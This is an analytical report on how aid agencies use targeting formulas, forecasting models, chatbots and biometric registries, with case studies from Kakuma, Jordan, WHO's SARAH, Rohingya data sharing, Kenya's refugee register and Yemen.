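WFP could not provide close to 70 percent of a full ration in Kakuma, a camp of about 300,000 refugees in northern Kenya. Its expected contributions for the country fell by 30 percent in 2025. In June, the agency suspended cash transfers to more than 700,000 refugees, and in July it cut food rations to as low as 32 percent of the minimum food basket, its standard for a full ration, according to WFP. Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno (2025), in *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death*, trace the shortage to the US decision to stop funding WFP.

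Until August 2025, everyone in Kakuma received the same ration. WFP then began giving out food by category. Kenya's refugee department developed the new system with WFP, UNHCR and others, and led its introduction. WFP and UNHCR had refined the categories using household data from a government registry.

| Category | Ration in August 2025 | Ration in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: most vulnerable | 40% | 80% |
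| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 20% | 60% |
| 3: partly self-reliant | None | 20% |
| 4: self-reliant | None | None |

In August, 69 percent of refugees in Kakuma, neighbouring Kalobeyei and the Dadaab camps received food, according to WFP (2025), and the other 31 percent received none. For Kakuma alone, researchers with nine years' experience in the camp, writing in allAfrica's *Kenya*, put the share cut off at a third, while Murphy and colleagues put it at half.

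Category 1 contained about 29 percent of Kakuma's households, according to the development magazine D+C. If this also held for people across the camps, about 40 percent of refugees were in Category 2. Category 1 received 40 percent of a full ration and Category 2 received 20 percent, so the average was roughly 0.29 × 40 + 0.40 × 20, or about 20 percent. An equal split would have given everyone that amount. The tiers doubled it for Category 1, made no difference to Category 2 and left the rest with nothing. The missing 80 percent was due to a lack of funding, which no method of selection could have fixed.

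Many families were probably in the wrong tier. The Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025) describes errors in both directions, with better-off households in the top tier and desperate ones in Categories 3 and 4. The researchers in Kakuma also heard of many mistakes. Louise, a jobless single mother of young children, told them she was in Category 3, although she seems to fit the description of Category 1. These accounts don't establish an error rate, but WFP planned an extra distribution in September for families whom a review had moved to a higher category, so it accepted that at least some placements needed correcting.

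The researchers argue that tiers are a bad fit for Kakuma. Almost everyone there is poor, and families with a little more usually share it, so giving food to someone who could manage without it wastes little, but a family wrongly placed in Category 3 or 4 lost its whole ration. The Lebanon study partly supports this argument, citing evidence that a formula wrongly excludes more people when the population is more alike. None of the refugees the team interviewed supported the tiers. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," said Amina, a mother of two.

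WFP defends the tiers as a way to get limited food to those in greatest need first. An equal split would have cut the ration of a household headed by a child from 40 percent to 20 percent. That is a serious loss, but WFP could justify giving a third of the refugees less than an equal share only if it could reliably tell who was self-reliant. Most businesses in the camp depend on money from aid, according to the researchers, so even a correct classification could soon be out of date. One shopkeeper, who had recently closed his shop, told them that WFP's cash transfers had paid for about 90 percent of the goods he sold.

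According to the researchers, the cuts and the new system also led to protests, in which police killed at least two people. The researchers mainly blame donors for the crisis.

More funding has since reduced hunger, but the tiers remain. WFP later gave Category 3 households a $4 cash transfer, and it reports assisting 547,368 refugees across the camps at the higher rates in April 2026. The gap between Categories 1 and 3 has also grown from 40 to 60 percent of a full ration, so a family placed in the wrong tier now loses more food than it would have in August 2025, though it is less likely to starve.

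### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan's government runs a similar system for its own citizens. Its National Aid Fund manages Takaful, which began in 2019 with World Bank support and pays families the equivalent of about $56 to $192 a month, according to New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The Bank finances the programme but does not decide which families receive the money. Takaful is separate from the proxy means test that WFP, UNHCR and the Bank developed together in Jordan.

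Takaful first screens out families that do not meet basic conditions, then ranks the rest by economic vulnerability. It uses 57 indicators, including household size and ownership of cars, livestock or businesses (Toh and Braunschweiger, *Jordan*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) argues that the ranking contains errors and relies on stereotypes about poverty. According to AP's *Rights group* (2023), the ranking leaves out some needy people, including owners of modest businesses.

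Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and analysed World Bank documents. This is good evidence of how the formula can go wrong. For example, owning a car can make a family look better off, even though the car may be worth little and be their only way to get to work. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, or whether another method would make fewer mistakes with the same budget.

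The Bank has acknowledged that programmes aimed at the poor are prone to error and miss many of the people they are meant to reach, according to the group's summary, which the AI Incident Database has reposted. The Bank has responded by financing technologies that it expects to make selection more accurate. In Lebanon, however, neither a household survey nor a more complex model reduced exclusion error by more than four percentage points, which suggests modest gains at best.

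Human Rights Watch wants the World Bank and Jordan to phase out this kind of selection and move towards universal social protection. That would end most disputes over rankings. But with a fixed budget, the poorest would receive less, as they would have with equal rations in Kakuma. The proposal is more realistic in Jordan than in a refugee camp, because a government can raise taxes or move money from other programmes, while WFP depends on donations.

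### Can recipients understand the score?

The best argument for a formula is that it applies the same criteria to everyone, so a local official can't quietly move a relative up the list. Staff can also change the eligibility cutoff when funding changes, without new interviews.

Recipients often see only the result of the selection, not how it was made. CAMEALEON's *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-up* (2025), which draws on three studies of aid programmes in Lebanon, reports that recipients and non-recipients found the selection opaque and the feedback channels unresponsive. De Soye and Saghir argue in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (2026) that Lebanon's proxy means test feeds misinformation and mistrust and worsens tensions between Lebanese and Syrians.

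Agencies choose much of this opacity, since they could give Rahel a page like the table above. WFP's evaluators found that the agency still restricts information about selection in several countries, and that criticism came more from ignorance of its practices than from opposition to a particular method. One reason for secrecy is that families might hide assets if they knew the weights. That risk is real for questions about phones and furniture, but much smaller for a formula like Lebanon's, which relies heavily on ages, family size and education that UNHCR has already recorded.

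Publishing the weights would not settle every complaint. Rahel can correct a wrong fact about her family, but she has nothing to correct if every fact is right and her family is poorer than most families with the same recorded facts.

Simpler rules are not necessarily more acceptable. In the experiment by Baliki and colleagues, families dropped by the categorical score appealed more often than those dropped by the proxy means tests. This may be a sign of lower acceptance, as the evaluators conclude, but the categorical score also selected families less well, so more of those it dropped may have had good reason to complain. Half of the households appealed even when no method found them eligible. Where most applicants are in need, many will object to any list that leaves them out.

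Community selection is no more accurate than a proxy means test, but it can leave people more satisfied with the programme, according to research that Altındağ and colleagues cite. An agency could therefore use a formula for the first ranking and ask people who know the families to check it. These reviewers would have to look beyond the households just above the cut-off, since some of the very poorest may have scored well above it.

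## How is AI used for forecasting, analysis and answering questions?

Errors in a targeting formula affect individual households, while a bad forecast can leave a whole district short of aid. Mistakes in a damage map or supply plan waste time and money, but people on the ground often notice them within days. A faulty summary or transcript stays on file and can influence a decision months later. A chatbot's wrong answer goes directly to the user, who may act on it the same day.

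### Finding outbreaks in the news

WHO uses Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) to look for outbreaks that have already begun. The system gathers news reports, social media posts and other public material in many languages. *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* reported that it drew on more than 13,000 sources. The software sorts articles by keyword into categories such as diseases and symptoms. Users narrow them down with saved filters, called boards, and an analyst reads the remaining articles and checks possible threats against official sources. EIOS users can therefore miss an outbreak if no article about it reaches the board or if the analyst overlooks one that does.

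More than 125 WHO member states use EIOS, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). WHO wants every country to be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours by 2030.

The most careful test comes from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks in July 2023, when the institute's staff reported 20 threats. The institute's usual board, with 56 sources, had picked up 15 of them by the day of screening. Staff had to screen 1,138 articles, or about 76 for each threat the board picked up. An evaluator also screened a board with over 1,000 sources, which picked up one more threat and was about half a day faster, but contained 35,546 articles. At ten seconds an article, finding the extra threat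 would have taken about 96 more hours of reading.

The other four threats reached the institute through restricted official channels, and three of them appeared in public sources only later. The sample of twenty threats is small and includes only those the team knew about, so the true detection rate may be lower. The evaluators also found that 21 of the 56 sources had stopped supplying articles, although EIOS still listed 16 of those as active.

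EIOS can help agencies detect health events earlier. Using it, South Korea's disease control agency found 425 health events in 99,945 articles between June and October 2023, according to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The agency detected eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. Part of that lead is probably the time WHO needs to verify an event. On WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* page, an official of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits the system with roughly 10 to 15 percent of official reports of exceptional animal disease events.

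All of this depends on people reading the articles. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) tested whether outbreaks could be detected from the number of articles alone. It compared the dates of sudden rises in flu articles in 24 countries with laboratory-confirmed cases. In 19 of the countries, the number of EIOS articles did not signal any outbreak within two weeks of its start. Seasonal flu is hard to detect this way because reporters seldom write about the winter's first ordinary cases, and a strange new disease would attract attention sooner. But the paper also found that sparse reporting slowed detection, particularly in poorer countries, where official surveillance also tends to be weakest.

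In autumn 2025, WHO released EIOS 2.0, which adds AI and new data sources, according to the newsletter of the team that runs it (EIOS, 2025). All three studies used older data, so none of them measures what the new AI contributes. The European Commission's science service, which helped to build EIOS, found in exploratory research that AI can combine scattered outbreak reports faster than people can. It still considers human oversight essential before anyone uses these tools in real surveillance (Joint Research Centre, *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026).

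### Estimating hunger today and in 60 days

WFP uses phone surveys where it can for HungerMap, the hunger-tracking map that staff use in Somalia. Interviewers ask households what they have eaten in the past seven days, and WFP calculates the share in each region without enough food. In 2023 it had daily surveys in nearly 20 countries.

Elsewhere, a model estimates the current share. Its inputs include conflict deaths, rainfall, vegetation, cereal prices and the brightness of lights at night, according to WFP slides in Global Nutrition Cluster's *HungerMap LIVE* (2021). The model is a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. WFP tested it by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the survey data, training the model on the rest and comparing its estimates with the hidden answers. In 2024, WFP used these estimates in 56 countries,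 most of those on the map, and was piloting forecasts in five, according to slides it presented at the Joint Research Centre.

*Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Räth and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that predicts insufficient food consumption for the next 60 days in regions of Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. Most of the researchers worked for the World Food Programme (WFP). Besides past survey results, the model can use data on weather, conflict deaths, food prices, inflation and exchange rates, as well as the dates of Ramadan, when reported food consumption visibly changes.

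The method, reservoir computing, passes each day's data through a network with a memory of earlier days:

new state = tanh(A × old state + W × today's data)

forecast for tomorrow = V × (new state and its squares)

The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A and W contain random numbers that never change, and only V is learned from past data, through a regression. This leaves few weights to learn, which helps when there are only a few years of surveys. Each day's forecast serves as input for the next day's, for 60 days, so errors can build up. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers ran 100 versions with different random numbers and took the median.

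The hunger forecasting model was tested on 12 periods, one starting each month from June 2022 to May 2023, and was trained each time on data from before the period. The average error was about 5 percentage points, but it rose to about 10 where hunger got much worse. In a region of two million people, an error of 10 points is roughly 200,000 people. The test did not account for delays in the data, so live forecasts could be less accurate.

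Herteux and colleagues then sorted the forecasts by whether the share of hungry households rose by more than four percentage points, fell by more than four, or stayed in between. The model picked the right one of these three outcomes 48 percent of the time. They report an accuracy of 33 percent for deterioration alone, but this can't be accuracy in the usual sense, because a model that picks the right outcome 48 percent of the time must be right at least that often about whether hunger got worse. The figure may be closer to the share of deteriorations that the model caught. The model did better than the other methods they tried, but the researchers acknowledge that it tends to predict stability and catches few deteriorations. A forecast of "no change" is therefore a weak reason to send food elsewhere.

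WFP launched a new version of the map in April 2026, as Dawan Africa's *WFP launches AI-powered system to track and predict global hunger* (2026) reported. It covers more than 50 countries and offers AI-assisted forecasts for the 16 where hunger is worst. WFP built the predictive models with support from Google, and its announcement gives no accuracy figure for them. When it launched its AI strategy, WFP claimed that AI had improved the accuracy of hunger forecasts by "up to 85 percent", but it gave no baseline or method, so nobody can compare this figure with the 2023 results. The new models will also have less data, since WFP says its data collection has shrunk by 25 percent in a year.

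### Forecasting where people will flee

UNHCR has used a predictive tool called Project Jetson to anticipate humanitarian needs in Somalia and Brazil. UNHCR's *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026) describes a pilot in Somalia that analyses possible movements of refugees and internally displaced people, and similar trials in East Africa, the Sahel and Latin America. The release contains no error rates for these pilots. UNHCR warns that data gaps, bias and sudden shocks can make models less reliable. Sudden shocks are a serious limitation for displacement forecasts because they often cause people to flee.

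UNHCR has worked with Brunel University on agent-based simulations of how many refugees might return to Ukraine. In this kind of model, many simulated people follow set rules, and researchers count how many return under different assumptions. The results can help staff plan for several possible futures, but they don't establish which one is likely.

UNHCR's plans also include a global early-warning system. In its 2025 approach to AI, UNHCR wrote that the system "delivers high-resolution forecasts" of the scale, timing and direction of displacement, using data on conflict, climate and economic conditions together with anonymized refugee data. Eleven months later, UNHCR (2026) described such a system as something it could create in the future. UNHCR already has Country 360, a set of dashboards that combines more than 40 datasets on topics such as population, warehouses and access to asylum.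 The early-warning system is best treated as a plan, and its accuracy cannot be judged until it makes forecasts that can be compared with events.

Even an accurate forecast could do harm, because a government that expects 50,000 refugees next month might close the border instead of putting up shelters.

### Damage maps and supply plans

After a disaster, the World Food Programme (WFP) uses a tool called DEEP to find damaged buildings in drone images. In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona displaced over 12,000 people in the Dominican Republic and left more than a million without clean water. WFP says DEEP scanned drone images and produced a heat map of the damage within hours, whereas manual assessment could take weeks. Staff used the results to decide which areas to help first and to map access roads.

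The claim about speed is plausible. Digital Watch's *AI in practice across the UN system* describes a project with a similar tool at UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, which reports a similar reduction in time, from days or weeks to hours. Neither account gives the share of damaged homes that the software misses. Drone images show roofs, so a house full of mud may look intact. To measure that share, staff would have to check some of the places that the software did not mark as damaged, as with UNHCR's anomaly flags.

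WFP says SCOUT, its tool for planning supplies, saved it $6 million, a figure that depends on an estimate of what the agency would have spent without the tool. UNHCR has smaller projects of this type, such as predicting pharmacy stocks in Tanzania and analysing fuel use in Burundi. Errors in these systems usually show up quickly, because a pharmacist can see when a medicine has run out. A bad plan can still leave patients without medicine, but staff can compare each prediction with what the clinic used and correct the model the next month.

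### Drafting plans and researching laws

UNHCR staff use an internal assistant called SHAPE to search databases and guidance, summarize long documents and analyse field reports. It helped them draft the agency's 2026 to 2029 strategy for Bangladesh. According to UNHCR, people double-checked the underlying data and the outputs, and the time saved was "enormous". A senior officer said the tool had freed up hours for staff to sit with refugees and test assumptions. UNHCR doesn't say how many hours were saved or how many errors the checkers found.

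Checking works best against invented facts, because a reader can look up a number or a quotation. Omissions are much harder to notice. Suppose 200 field reports mention water shortages and three mention girls who stopped using a latrine because men wait outside it. A summary could describe the water shortages accurately and leave out the latrine. A strategy based on that summary would then include no money for lights or locks, even though every sentence in the summary would pass a fact check.

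UNHCR wants to use AI to transcribe, translate and analyse refugees' anonymized comments from interviews and group discussions. This could let the agency consider far more comments than it does now. Reading a random sample of the original comments would show staff what the analysis leaves out.

Another tool helps staff research laws and policies on refugees, displaced people and stateless people in more than 200 countries. UNHCR lists invented laws among the known weaknesses of AI, and an invented law would be dangerous in legal advice. Staff can catch this mistake by checking the original text, but they may skip that check when they are in a hurry, especially if the tool has been right many times before.

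### Recording refugee status interviews

The staff tools that come closest to decisions about individuals are those used in refugee status determination. The procedure has long delays, and UNHCR is developing a tool to find out why. The tool uses process mining, which reconstructs the path of each case from the times recorded at each step. It might show, for example, that applicants who need a certain interpreter wait four months longer, and managers could then hire another one.

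UNHCR says the tool is "not aimed at automating eligibility decisions", but it could still affect those decisions indirectly. If managers use the results to set time limits for each step, staff may spend less time on complicated cases, which need the most time.

UNHCR plans to transcribe interviews automatically, which it hopes will save up to 25,000 hours a year, or about one hour per three-hour interview. Interviewers who no longer have to type can also pay more attention to the applicant, and UNHCR expects the records to be more accurate. Both would help applicants, since bad manual notes can harm them too.

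UNHCR acknowledges that its interviews are hard to transcribe because they often involve an interpreter and several languages, and the recordings vary in quality. In Iraq, the agency is building a language model to transcribe Sorani Kurdish and other local languages, because ordinary software has little data in these languages to learn from.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another UN agency, has used automatic transcription in most of its public meetings since 2022, saving several million Swiss francs, according to Digital Watch. WIPO trained its models on UN vocabulary and takes the sound directly from the interpreters' channels. Delegates who find a mistake can check the public webcast, which has a time stamp for every word. Asylum interviews, however, are private, and applicants may not see the transcript until it has already counted against them.

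If a three-hour interview contains 15,000 words and the software gets 99 percent of them right, 150 will be wrong. Most of these errors will be harmless, but a few may be in names, places or dates.

Rahel, for instance, tells her interviewer that soldiers raided her street on 13 May and that her family fled on 15 May. The interpreter says "the thirteenth", but the software writes "the thirtieth", so the transcript shows the family fleeing 15 days before the raid. An officer who reads the file months later may conclude that Rahel invented the raid, and may then doubt the rest of her account, including events that no document or witness can confirm. The transcription error could damage her credibility in this way even though no machine took part in the decision.

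The mistake is hard to catch because the sentence reads well. Listening to the whole recording would take three hours, three times as long as UNHCR hopes to save. A quicker safeguard would be to read the main names and dates back to Rahel before she leaves. The officer could also replay the relevant minute of the recording and ask her about any contradiction before holding it against her.

### Chatbots for refugees

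UNHCR has not yet announced the launch of an assistant like the one that gave Rahel wrong advice about moving house. Its Help websites, which explain registration, legal aid, schooling and other services in each country, are live. As of July 2026, they did not yet include Help.AI, an assistant that would use those pages to answer questions in several languages. UNHCR called adding such a tool the "next phase" and said its Digital Gateway was still in development.

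Besides getting information, refugees could use the Digital Gateway to register, look up their cases, get financial assistance and book appointments, with an AI assistant to guide them. This could save Rahel a day's travel to a UNHCR office. But a misunderstanding could also harm her in more ways, because a wrong entry could end up in her record and a missed appointment could delay her case.

Tying Help.AI to official pages should reduce the risk of invented answers, but it would not rule out the kind of mistake Rahel encountered. An assistant can still apply one country's rules to a refugee in another, or repeat outdated rules from an official page. UNHCR could limit the harm by linking each answer to its source page and passing questions about deadlines, documents and payments to a person.

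Some UN agencies already offer chatbots to the public. In Paraguay, a UNHCR assistant helps refugees write business plans, and UNHCR plans to introduce it in neighbouring countries. In India, the UN Population Fund's (UNFPA) chatbot JustAsk! answers young people's questions about sexual and reproductive health. Wrong answers from either can do serious harm, since bad business advice can cost a family its savings and bad health advice can be even more damaging.

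### WHO's SARAH

WHO released a public chatbot called SARAH (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) on 2 April 2024, according to Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO unveils a digital health promoter harnessing generative AI for public health* (2024). It appeared as a human-like avatar and discussed topics such as mental health and healthy habits in eight languages.

Mistakes by SARAH, the WHO's health chatbot, became public within weeks of its launch. Nix (2024), in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*, reported that SARAH described the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab as still in clinical trials, although US regulators had approved it in January 2023. When asked whether hepatitis deaths were rising, it gave details from a recent WHO report only after a second prompt. It also could not answer when a radiologist asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

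SARAH ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with data up to September 2021, which explains the outdated answer about the drug. WHO had also programmed the chatbot not to discuss specific drugs, and that restriction failed. A current model that looks up recent pages would probably avoid the outdated answer. The failed restriction is a reason to test whether a chatbot stays within its limits before releasing it.

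WHO replied that SARAH was still a prototype. Its website carried a warning that answers might not always be accurate, and its director of digital health, Alain Labrique, said such technology could not replace a trained clinician. WHO first told reporters that it was checking for a lag in updating the hepatitis data, and later attributed the problem to GPT-3.5, according to The Star's *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers* (2024).

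SARAH also used people's cameras to respond to their facial expressions. WHO's communications director said that sessions were anonymous and that SARAH deleted the expressions after 30 seconds. These measures protect users' privacy but make it harder for WHO to find and warn someone who received a dangerous answer.

The reports show that SARAH made mistakes, but they cover too few questions to establish how often. OECD's *WHO's AI Chatbot SARAH Spreads Health Misinformation Due to Inaccurate Responses* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the spread of misinformation as potential. The warning on WHO's website was honest, but users had little way of telling which answers it applied to. People are likely to trust a health chatbot more if it carries WHO's name.

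### The refugee who did not exist

In 2025, the United Nations University's policy research centre created two AI characters. Ask Amina plays a Sudanese refugee in a camp in Chad, and Ask Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's war. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) explains how they work. AI programs called "anthropologist agents" collect cultural and background information. When someone asks a question, the software retrieves relevant passages from this collection, and a language model uses them to answer in character.

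Albrecht saw possible uses in quick needs assessments and in simulated conversations with people aid workers can't easily reach. Abdalla could help mediators practise for negotiations. Albrecht also warned of biased answers and misrepresenting vulnerable people.

The idea of AI-generated refugees met strong resistance at a workshop for aid organizations in May 2025. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories, according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*. The makers answered that they wanted to start a discussion about the technology and were "not proposing these as solutions for the UN," the article reports. United Nations University also said the characters were not ready for use.

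That reply is partly fair, since a workshop experiment doesn't determine anyone's rations. For training, an invented character may also be less intrusive than asking a real refugee to relive an attack for each new group of staff. But using Amina to assess needs is riskier. Her answers can only draw on the documents in her collection and what the language model already contains, so they can't include the news that the camp's well failed last night. If an agency planned its aid around her answers, it could miss the problem and still believe it had consulted refugees.

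Albrecht's paper recommends that affected communities help govern such characters, with the power to approve or change what the characters say. To do that properly, an agency would have to find and consult refugees from the camp, and it could then ask them directly about their needs.

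## What harm has come from data and identity systems?

Rahel's family is fictional, but real refugees, and some people who were never refugees, have lost food, legal identity or control of their data through systems like the ones that registered her. In most of the well-documented cases, the software worked as its designers intended, and the harm came from false information in the records or from what governments, thieves and the organizations themselves did with the data.

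### Rohingya data in Myanmar

Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, along with biometric and other data. The refugees had fled crimes against humanity in Myanmar, which was to use the data to decide whom to let back in. Human Rights Watch (2021) traced part of the data to UNHCR.

UNHCR and Bangladesh signed a data-sharing agreement in January 2018 and began a joint registration that June. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about relatives and home villages. Each refugee over 12 got a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other aid. By June 2021 the registration covered 854,024 people, according to UNHCR (2021).

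UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no role in drawing up the lists for Myanmar, but confirmed that the data in the lists from 2019 onwards came from non-digital versions of data it had collected, such as images of thumbprints. Bangladesh sent its first lists in 2018, so some of the 830,000 entries may not contain UNHCR's data.

Automation played a small part, and nothing suggests that an algorithm picked the names or matched anyone wrongly. But the biometrics made the lists more dangerous, because a thumbprint can identify refugees who give a different name out of fear of the authorities.

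The main dispute is about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had thought the registration was only a headcount and a way to get the card and services. One of them noticed on his way home that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing data with Myanmar on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. An officer did ask the 24th refugee for permission, but he needed the card and didn't think he could refuse.

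UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) gives a very different account, in which staff asked every family separately about Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages and confirmed their consent at least twice before taking a signature. It also says that those who refused received the same aid as everyone else. In its answers to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees.

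Twenty-four interviews aren't enough to establish what happened to more than 800,000 people, especially as 21 of the 24 people interviewed were on lists that Myanmar had approved. But the receipt and a radio broadcast are also evidence. In September 2018, a UNHCR officer told listeners of a Rohingya radio show that the Smart Card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said that Bangladesh would share limited details with Myanmar, but didn't say that Myanmar would use them to assess who could return.

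UNHCR has said only that the vast majority agreed, and could help settle the matter by publishing the number of refusals. Rohingya were protesting in the camps that autumn, partly because they feared the data would help to send them back. If almost nobody refused despite these fears, many people probably either didn't understand the question or didn't feel free to say no.

UNHCR had a serious reason for wanting the data to reach Myanmar. Most Rohingya have no papers to show where they came from, and a record of their former homes could support their right to return. However, UNHCR could have kept that record until a particular refugee wanted to return. Its guidelines say it should not share information on individual cases with the country a refugee has fled. Its data policy also requires an impact assessment, a written review of possible harm, before risky transfers of this kind. UNHCR carried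 out several risk assessments but told Human Rights Watch that it had not done a "full-fledged" impact assessment.

Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return, or 5 percent of the names. All 21 interviewees on the approved lists went into hiding in other camps. Twelve had been added to the lists in 2019, when the data came from the joint registration. By June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps back to Myanmar. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the sharing, but that is hard to reconcile with families leaving their huts in fear.

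UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch asked the agency to investigate the 2018 registration and to let people withdraw their consent. Withdrawing consent could keep a family off future lists, but it wouldn't retrieve files already in Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021.

### Kenyans on the refugee register

In Kenya, data and identity systems harmed citizens who had registered as refugees to get food. Drought pushed many Kenyan Somali families into the camps around Dadaab from the 1990s onwards. One man told Human Rights Watch that his parents took him there when he was eight, after their 50 cows died. Some families stayed for years, others for a few hours. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives an estimate of 40,000 Kenyans on the refugee register, including children whom adults had presented as refugees. From 2007, registration included fingerprints.

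Many of them discovered the problem when they turned 18 and applied for a national identity card, as every Kenyan must. Officials check each applicant's fingerprints and personal details against the refugee register and reject anyone who appears on it. Without the card, a Kenyan can't open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. One man was offered a full scholarship to study engineering in Turkey but couldn't get a passport. Another finished a technology course in Nairobi but never formally graduated, because he needed an identity card to rent the gown.

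The fingerprint match in these cases is usually correct, and the applicant was registered at Dadaab as a child. The error is in the record, which wrongly lists the child as a refugee, so a better scanner would only find more such people. Officials treat a match as proof of foreign nationality, although it proves only that the person was once registered.

UNHCR registered refugees on Kenya's behalf for more than two decades. When the government took over in 2016, UNHCR gave it access to the registration system without taking extra steps to tell the people registered. UNHCR says Kenya's National Registration Bureau also took refugees' fingerprints at the time and could use them to identify Kenyans among them. Fifteen of the 16 affected people Human Rights Watch interviewed remembered only UNHCR staff. Any such checks would have missed most children, who were too young to have a national identity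 record for comparison.

According to Human Rights Watch, people have no procedure for asking UNHCR to remove a profile. The Kenyan government instead set up committees in 2015 and 2019 to vet people who said they were citizens. People often stayed on the register even after a committee had cleared them. Two people with clearance letters from 2020 and 2021 were still on it when they, a third applicant and the rights group Haki na Sheria took the government and UNHCR to court.

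The High Court in Garissa ruled largely in their favour in January 2025. Kenya Law's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the published judgment, contains three findings that matter beyond this case:

- Registering as a refugee, even by lying, does not cost a Kenyan their citizenship by birth. The judge blamed the lie on hunger and on the state's failure to provide food and services.
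- People whom a committee had cleared were entitled to leave the register, and the government had 60 days to remove them. The judge would not declare the others citizens without vetting, but ordered the government to restart it.
- The claim that UNHCR had violated people's rights by handing over their data failed, because the petitioners had not proved a specific breach with enough precision.

UNHCR did not take part in the case, and no one examined its reasons or safeguards in court. The judge also struck out an expert report from the campaign group Privacy International because nobody had asked the court's permission to submit it. The third finding is therefore weak evidence of whether the handover was sound.

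The government appealed, and in November 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the High Court's orders until it decides the case. The original 60-day deadline had already passed in March. In Kenya Law's *Attorney General & 3 others v Initiative & 3 others* (2025), three judges accepted that removing people quickly could endanger national security, public money and personal data. They thought "damages" could make up for the applicants' suffering in the meantime. Money might replace lost wages, but it is a poor substitute for a university place at 19.

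The full appeal still seems to be pending. In April 2026 Kenya's refugee commissioner said the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and was working on another 26,000, according to *Stateless At Home* (2026), a report by the news agency IPS. The petitioners had counted 14,762 cleared people in Garissa county and more than 4,500 in neighbouring Wajir, so the commissioner's figure may leave some out. Adan Gure, who passed the vetting in 2020, was told to expect his card within three months but was still waiting almost six years later.

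The government could fix much of this without changing the database. Registration clerks could let a clearance letter override a match. The security checks take time, as the commissioner says, but people like Gure have already been through them.

### Food and fingerprints in Yemen

In Yemen, people lost food because of a dispute over whether WFP would collect biometrics. In December 2018, WFP discovered that a local partner was systematically diverting donated food. The partner had ties to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, Sana'a, and much of the north. WFP then pushed harder for biometric registration so it could check for itself who was receiving the food.

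The Houthi authorities signed a concept note on biometrics in January 2019 but raised objections in April, according to WFP (2019). *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) reports that Houthi leaders had realized the new system would bypass their supervision. They wanted a Sana'a-based welfare agency to run it instead.

In June, WFP stopped general food distributions to 850,000 people in Sana'a city but kept its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers. WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* called the decision a last resort and said distributions would resume only after an agreement on biometric registration. Families lost their rations because two authorities couldn't agree on who should control the data, not because a scanner failed to recognize them.

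The Houthis argued that WFP's control of the data broke Yemeni law. A senior Houthi official said WFP had refused the alternatives they offered, such as ration cards or cash. He also pointed out that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against them. The Houthis also suggested that WFP might be a front for intelligence work. According to PRIO's *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, WFP's partnership with the data company Palantir lent credence to this charge.

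WFP had the stronger case on the main point. Food had gone missing through a partner linked to the authorities, and a welfare agency under the same authorities could hardly provide an independent check. But that didn't mean WFP had to insist on biometrics. Cards and phone calls to recipients would have given it some assurance, though less than iris scans. In Uganda, WFP kept feeding refugees for more than two years without full biometric checks, although it did so because of a pandemic and had no comparable evidence of diversion there.

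The two sides signed an agreement on 3 August 2019, and WFP said food would return to the city after about two months without rations. In *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019), WFP also announced that it would register 9 million people in Houthi-controlled areas.

Very little of that registration happened in the years that followed. WFP (2022), an internal audit, found that the agency had finished a pilot with about 60,000 people in the north in June 2021. By May 2022 it had not begun the next stage, which was meant to cover 9.6 million people, and the Houthi authorities had not approved the plan. Yemen's internationally recognized government was also an obstacle, having told its own local authorities in December 2021 to stop allowing biometric registration.

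In 2021, WFP assisted 13.2 million people in Yemen using spreadsheets and other manual records, mainly in the north. The auditors rightly considered this a weaker control, but WFP could still deliver food on that scale without the system for which it had suspended rations in Sana'a. The suspension may have helped WFP win other concessions, such as better access for its staff, but it did little to get people registered relative to the hardship it caused them.

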